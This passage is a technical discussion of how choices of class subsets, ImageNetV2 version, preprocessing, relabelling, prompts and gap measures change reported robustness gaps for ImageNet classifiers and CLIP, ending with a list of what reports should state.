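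A negative gap on one test set also makes the average gap misleadingly small. Huang and colleagues report that CLIP's mean accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is 9.5 points below its ImageNet accuracy. Leaving out ImageNet-R, where the gap is negative, would raise the difference to 15.1 points. The ImageNet-A gap in their results, 18.9 points, is probably too small for the same reason that the ImageNet-R gap is negative.

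### The answers a model may give

A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes. On a test set with only 200 of those classes, the tester can score the classifier's top prediction from all 1,000 or from just the 200.

Restricting a network's answers to the 200 ImageNet-R classes can correct errors but can't introduce them, because a class that ranks first among all 1,000 also ranks first among any 200 that include it. Accuracy on both photographs and renditions therefore rises or stays the same, but the gap between them can grow or shrink. Suppose a network gets 82% of photographs and 30% of renditions right with all 1,000 answers available. If the restriction corrects 10 errors per 100 photographs and 6 per 100 renditions, the scores become 92% and 36%, and the gap grows from 52 to 56 points. If it corrects 14 errors per 100 renditions instead, the gap shrinks to 48 points.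 In both cases, restricting the answers on the renditions alone would give a misleadingly small gap.

Testing on a subset of classes can raise the scores themselves by a large amount. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50s, which scored between 75% and 77% on the full validation set. One of them scored 99.85% on ImageNette, which has ten very different ImageNet classes, with its predictions limited to those ten. Part of the difference comes from the easier classes and part from the shorter list of answers, and their results don't separate the two.

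### Matching ObjectNet's classes to ImageNet's

ObjectNet's class names don't always correspond one to one with ImageNet's. ObjectNet has a single class for chairs, while ImageNet has separate classes for folding chairs, rocking chairs and barber chairs. A tester who accepts any of the three still has to decide whether to add their probabilities or score only the top-ranked class. Suppose a network shown a chair assigns 25% to folding chair, 20% to rocking chair, 10% to barber chair and 30% to desk. Its top-ranked class is desk, which is wrong. If the tester adds the three chair probabilities first, the prediction is chair, with 55%, and counts as correct.

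The ImageNet baseline should be scored by the same rule as ObjectNet. If "rocking chair" counts as correct for any ObjectNet chair, it should also count for an ImageNet photograph of a folding chair. Otherwise the ImageNet task is harder than the ObjectNet task, and the reported gap is too small. Some errors are unavoidable under any mapping because some chairs, such as armchairs, belong to none of the three ImageNet chair classes.

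Models such as CLIP can classify images using any set of class names, so a tester can use all 313 ObjectNet classes instead of only the 113 it shares with ImageNet. Using all the classes makes the task harder, as Barbu and colleagues showed in their retraining experiment. Xing and colleagues report that a small CLIP model scores 33.3% on ObjectNet and 59.8% on ImageNet. The 26.5-point difference would be an accuracy gap only if both scores covered the shared classes.

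### The version of ImageNetV2

PNASNet's gap depends on the version of ImageNetV2: it is 10.7 points on MatchedFrequency, 2.7 on Threshold0.7 and −1.0 on TopImages. If a paper gives an ImageNetV2 score without naming the version, the score could therefore differ by nearly 12 points depending on which one was used.

MatchedFrequency is the best choice for a headline figure because Recht and colleagues used it for their main results, so new results can be compared with theirs. It is harder than they intended, so the gap on it doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall on an exact repeat of the validation set.

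Reporting accuracy on TopImages as well adds useful information. PNASNet scores 11.7 points lower on MatchedFrequency than on TopImages, and AlexNet scores 14.2 points lower. Both versions were new when Recht and colleagues ran these tests, so tuning on the original validation set can't explain the difference. Later researchers may have tuned their models on ImageNetV2 too, so this argument is weaker for recent models.

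### Resizing, cropping and extra views

A common way to prepare a picture is to shrink it until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keep the central 224 × 224 square. This keeps 77% of a square picture but only 57% of a 4:3 picture. Cropping may remove an object near the edge, and shrinking may leave a small object with too few pixels to recognise.

These choices affect the test sets differently. Borji's crops raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 20 to 30 points, and zooming in helped on ImageNet-A while slightly hurting on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for ZERO, which has CLIP vote over many altered copies of each picture:

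| Test set | Gap with one view (points) | Gap with ZERO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 18.9 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 20.6 | 21.2 |

The baseline in each column is accuracy on the full validation set under the same procedure. Voting removed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and hardly changed the other gaps. Someone who compared one model's ZERO score with another model's single-view score might mistake the effect of the procedure for robustness in the first model.

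Huang and colleagues tested two methods that adjust CLIP's representation of the class descriptions separately for each picture. Using more altered copies of each picture raised accuracy by 3.8 points for one method and 7.5 for the other.

Zimmerli and colleagues used each model's standard preprocessing, which is reasonable because a model usually works best on images prepared like its training images. But some of their models take images 224 pixels wide and others 384, almost three times as many pixels, so differences between those models may partly reflect resolution. For a single model's gap, preparing both test sets the same way matters most.

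### Relabelling one set or both

Researchers have repeatedly corrected the labels of the ImageNet validation set. The best-known correction is ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"), which Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Are we done with ImageNet?* They found that ReaL removed more than half of the labelling mistakes.

Correcting the labels for only one of the two test sets can produce an absurd gap. The table combines a ResNet-50's ordinary top-1 scores with multi-label scores from Shankar and colleagues, which accept any label that correctly describes the image.

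| ImageNet scoring | ImageNetV2 scoring | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original label (76.1%) | Original label (63.3%) | 12.8 |
| Any correct label (84.2%) | Any correct label (75.7%) | 8.5 |
| Any correct label (84.2%) | Original label (63.3%) | 20.9 |
| Original label (76.1%) | Any correct label (75.7%) | 0.4 |

Relabelling only ImageNet makes the network seem to lose 21 points, while relabelling only ImageNetV2 makes the loss almost disappear. The multi-label scores come from samples of 1,000 images, so these two gaps are illustrative, not precise.

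The size of the error also depends on the model. The new labels in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* raise top-1 accuracy on the validation set by up to 1.2 points for supervised models and by 5 to 6 points for language models that accept images. If one model of each kind has a 10-point gap under the original labels, correcting only the validation labels would widen the gap to at most 11.2 points for the supervised model and to 15 to 16 points for the language model. The language model would then look much less robust, although neither model's answers have changed.

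The difference may arise partly because supervised networks learn ImageNet's labelling habits. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examined 2,156 validation pictures with several objects. For 650 of them, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the official label. Models trained on ImageNet still predicted the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Learning these habits raises accuracy under the original labels but helps less on a new test set labelled with different habits. Part of an accuracy gap may therefore come from a change in labelling habits, even if the model recognises objects equally well in both test sets.

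Beyer and colleagues also found that gains on the original labels no longer predicted gains on ReaL as well as they once had, although the two were still related. Some recent models agreed with ReaL more often than the original labels did. For such models, a further gain on the original labels may come partly from reproducing their mistakes. This also affects effective robustness, because its curve is normally based on accuracy on the original labels.

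*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* compared single-label and multi-label scores for 57 leading models. Top-1 accuracy explained about 76% of the variation in multi-label accuracy, so the choice of labels can change how strong models rank, particularly when their scores are close.

#### Differences between the relabelling projects

"Relabelled ImageNet" can refer to different sets of images. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which compares earlier audits, one project covered 40% of the validation set and another covered 20% of each class, while ReaL aimed to correct the whole set. Estimates of the share of wrong labels also differ. *Flaws of ImageNet* includes an estimate of about 20% for the validation set, whereas *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* found about 12%. The latter paper argues that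 annotators cannot finish relabelling in one pass because they discover errors and unclear class definitions only as they work. Later versions of the labels may therefore give different scores.

Testers also have to decide how to handle images that have no correct label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* found that 3.8% of the ImageNet validation images (1,900 of 50,000) show no object from any ImageNet class. A model that gets 90% of the other 48,100 right scores 90% if the tester leaves these images out, but 86.6% if every answer on them counts as wrong. Dropping such images from only one of the two test sets changes the gap by up to a few points.

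One of the audits also found images that appear in both the ImageNet training and validation sets. A model may memorize these, which would slightly raise its baseline accuracy. Recht and colleagues looked for near-duplicates of training images when they built ImageNetV2, so memorization should raise accuracy less on that set.

### Class names and prompts

A CLIP model can classify pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. The tester writes a short text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP converts the picture and each prompt into a list of numbers and chooses the class whose prompt is most similar to the picture. Rewording the prompts therefore changes the classifier without changing the network.

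Class names can be ambiguous. If the tester uses only "crane" for both the bird and the machine, the two texts are identical and CLIP cannot choose between them. "Nail", which confused the crowd workers, could also confuse a model unless the text makes clear that it means the fastener.

Xing and colleagues change the prompt to suit the test set. They use "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R, "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch, and "This is a photo of a" for ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Zimmerli and colleagues instead prompt CLIP models with "a photo of a", which incorrectly describes most ImageNet-R images.

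The prompts in Xing and colleagues' tests identify the shift in the test images. This is realistic for someone sorting a collection they know to be drawings, but less suitable for testing how a model handles an unexpected change of style. It also makes comparisons with ordinary ImageNet classifiers harder, since they receive no such hint. Using the same neutral prompt on every set, and reporting the result with a specific prompt separately, would show how much the hint helps.

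Huang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the text can matter. They tested several methods that keep CLIP's networks fixed and adjust part of the prompt for each picture, using altered copies of the picture but no label. The adjusted part is made of numbers, not words. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 74.0% without adjustment, 71.7% with one method and 77.0% with another. The average drop over the four natural sets was 10.3 points with the first method and 8.7 with the second. These figures don't measure the effect of any particular wording, because the adjustment also uses information from the altered copies.

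A method called CoOp avoids this complication by learning one prompt from labelled training pictures and using it for every test picture. In the same study, it raised CLIP's average accuracy on synthetically corrupted pictures from 25.5% to 28.7%. This gain is better evidence that changing the text alone can change a robustness score, although the effect may differ on natural shifts. A related method that adapts the prompt to each picture scored only 24.1%, so learned prompts don't always help.

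Some prompts also describe the object. In *Prompting without Panic*, Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for visual features of each class and add the two most relevant to the prompt, mainly to make CLIP's confidence match its accuracy. The language model is given only the class names, so it receives no information about the test pictures. But a description of an animal's colours may help more with photographs than with black-and-white sketches, which could widen the accuracy gap between them.

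Models that don't use text need another way to produce ImageNet's classes. For three such models, Zimmerli and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained a new final layer on ImageNet. These models therefore learned from ImageNet's labels, while the CLIP models they were compared with used only text to define the classes. This extra training may partly explain any difference in robustness between the two groups.

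### Different measures of the same loss

Which model loses more can depend on how the gap is measured, even when the scores are the same. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and PNASNet's falls from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet loses more accuracy (12.5 points, compared with 10.7), but PNASNet has the larger relative increase in error rate (63%, compared with 29%).

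| Measure | AlexNet | PNASNet | Model that looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap (points) | 12.5 | 10.7 | PNASNet |
| Share of accuracy lost (%) | 22.1 | 12.9 | PNASNet |
| Growth in errors | 1.29 times | 1.63 times | AlexNet |
| Distance from the fitted line (points) | +1.5 | +0.4 | Little difference |

The share of accuracy lost is the gap divided by ImageNet accuracy. The growth in errors is the new error rate divided by the old one. AlexNet's error rate rises from 43.5% to 56.0%, and PNASNet's from 17.1% to 27.8%. PNASNet's error rate rises by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion, because it started lower.

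For the distance from the line, Recht and colleagues' formula predicts

1.11 × 56.5 − 20.2 = 42.5% for AlexNet, and

1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2 = 71.8% for PNASNet.

Both models score slightly above the prediction, but the differences are too small to show that either model is unusually robust. Rounding the coefficients could by itself shift PNASNet's result by about 0.4 points, and each ImageNetV2 score has a margin of error of about one point.

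The best measure depends on the purpose. The accuracy gap gives the number of additional errors per 100 pictures, which is what someone planning to use the classifier usually needs. The growth in errors is more informative if a system was designed to handle a certain error rate, but it can look alarming for a very accurate model, since an increase from 1% to 3% triples the errors. The distance from the line is the most useful of the four for finding out whether a training method gives robustness beyond ordinary accuracy.

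The gap alone is a poor way to rank methods, because it can grow even when accuracy improves on every test set. Huang and colleagues tested OnZeta, which estimates how common each class is as the test pictures arrive and adjusts CLIP's answers accordingly. It raised CLIP's accuracy on all five sets, by 4.4 points on ImageNet and an average of 2.7 points on the four natural sets, so the gap grew from 9.5 to 11.3 points.

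A method can have a smaller gap because its ImageNet accuracy is lower. Xing and colleagues compared their fine-tuning method with an earlier one that trains on ImageNet. On unaltered pictures, the new method averaged 33.3% over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and the earlier one averaged 32.7%. But the new method scored 52.4% on ImageNet, while the earlier one scored 61.7%. The new method's gap is about 10 points smaller, and its lower ImageNet accuracy accounts for more than 9 of those points.

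### How recent papers report the same sets

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 use some of the same test sets but report results that readers can't compare directly.

| Paper | Natural sets | Comparison with ImageNet | Main summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | All 1,000 classes | Average accuracy and its drop in points |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | ImageNet-R | The same 200 classes, with answers restricted to them on both sets | Share of accuracy lost, averaged with results for five other kinds of change |
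| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet | ImageNet accuracy in a separate column | Average accuracy over the four sets |

These choices can even change whether a model appears to gain or lose accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, CLIP's accuracy is 7.3 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and in Xing and colleagues', a smaller CLIP model's is 5.4 points higher. Zimmerli and colleagues report that four larger CLIP models lose 6.3% to 9.5% of their accuracy. The models differ, but the baseline probably explains why only the last comparison shows a loss.

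The two averages over four sets aren't comparable either, because Huang and colleagues include ImageNetV2, while Xing and colleagues include ObjectNet instead. Accuracy usually drops much less on ImageNetV2 than on ObjectNet.

Zimmerli and colleagues' choice of classes and answers is the fairest of the three for ImageNet-R, but their measure has a weakness. It is meant to estimate the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pictures right. After a change to the pictures, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong but 4 of the other 20 right, for a total of 72. The share of correct answers that became wrong is 12/80, or 15%, but the loss relative to the original accuracy is only 8/80, or 10%.

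To measure this bias, Zimmerli and colleagues compared the two calculations on 684 combinations of models and changes with the same pictures before and after. On average, the loss of accuracy was 3.1 percentage points below the true failure rate, which is large compared with the 6.3% to 9.5% they report for CLIP on ImageNet-R. The bias on ImageNet-R could be different, since its renditions have no matching photographs. The ImageNet-R figures are safer to read as relative differences in accuracy between two sets of pictures.

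### What a report should state

For readers to compare a gap with gaps from other papers, a report should state:

- both accuracies for each test set, with the number of pictures, in addition to any difference or average;
- the ImageNet classes in the baseline, the answers the model could choose from, and the rule for matching ObjectNet's classes;
- the version of ImageNetV2;
- the resizing, cropping and resolution, and the number of views of each picture;
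- the labels for each set, and the treatment of pictures with several correct labels or none;
- the exact class names and prompts for each set, if the model classifies pictures by comparing them with text.
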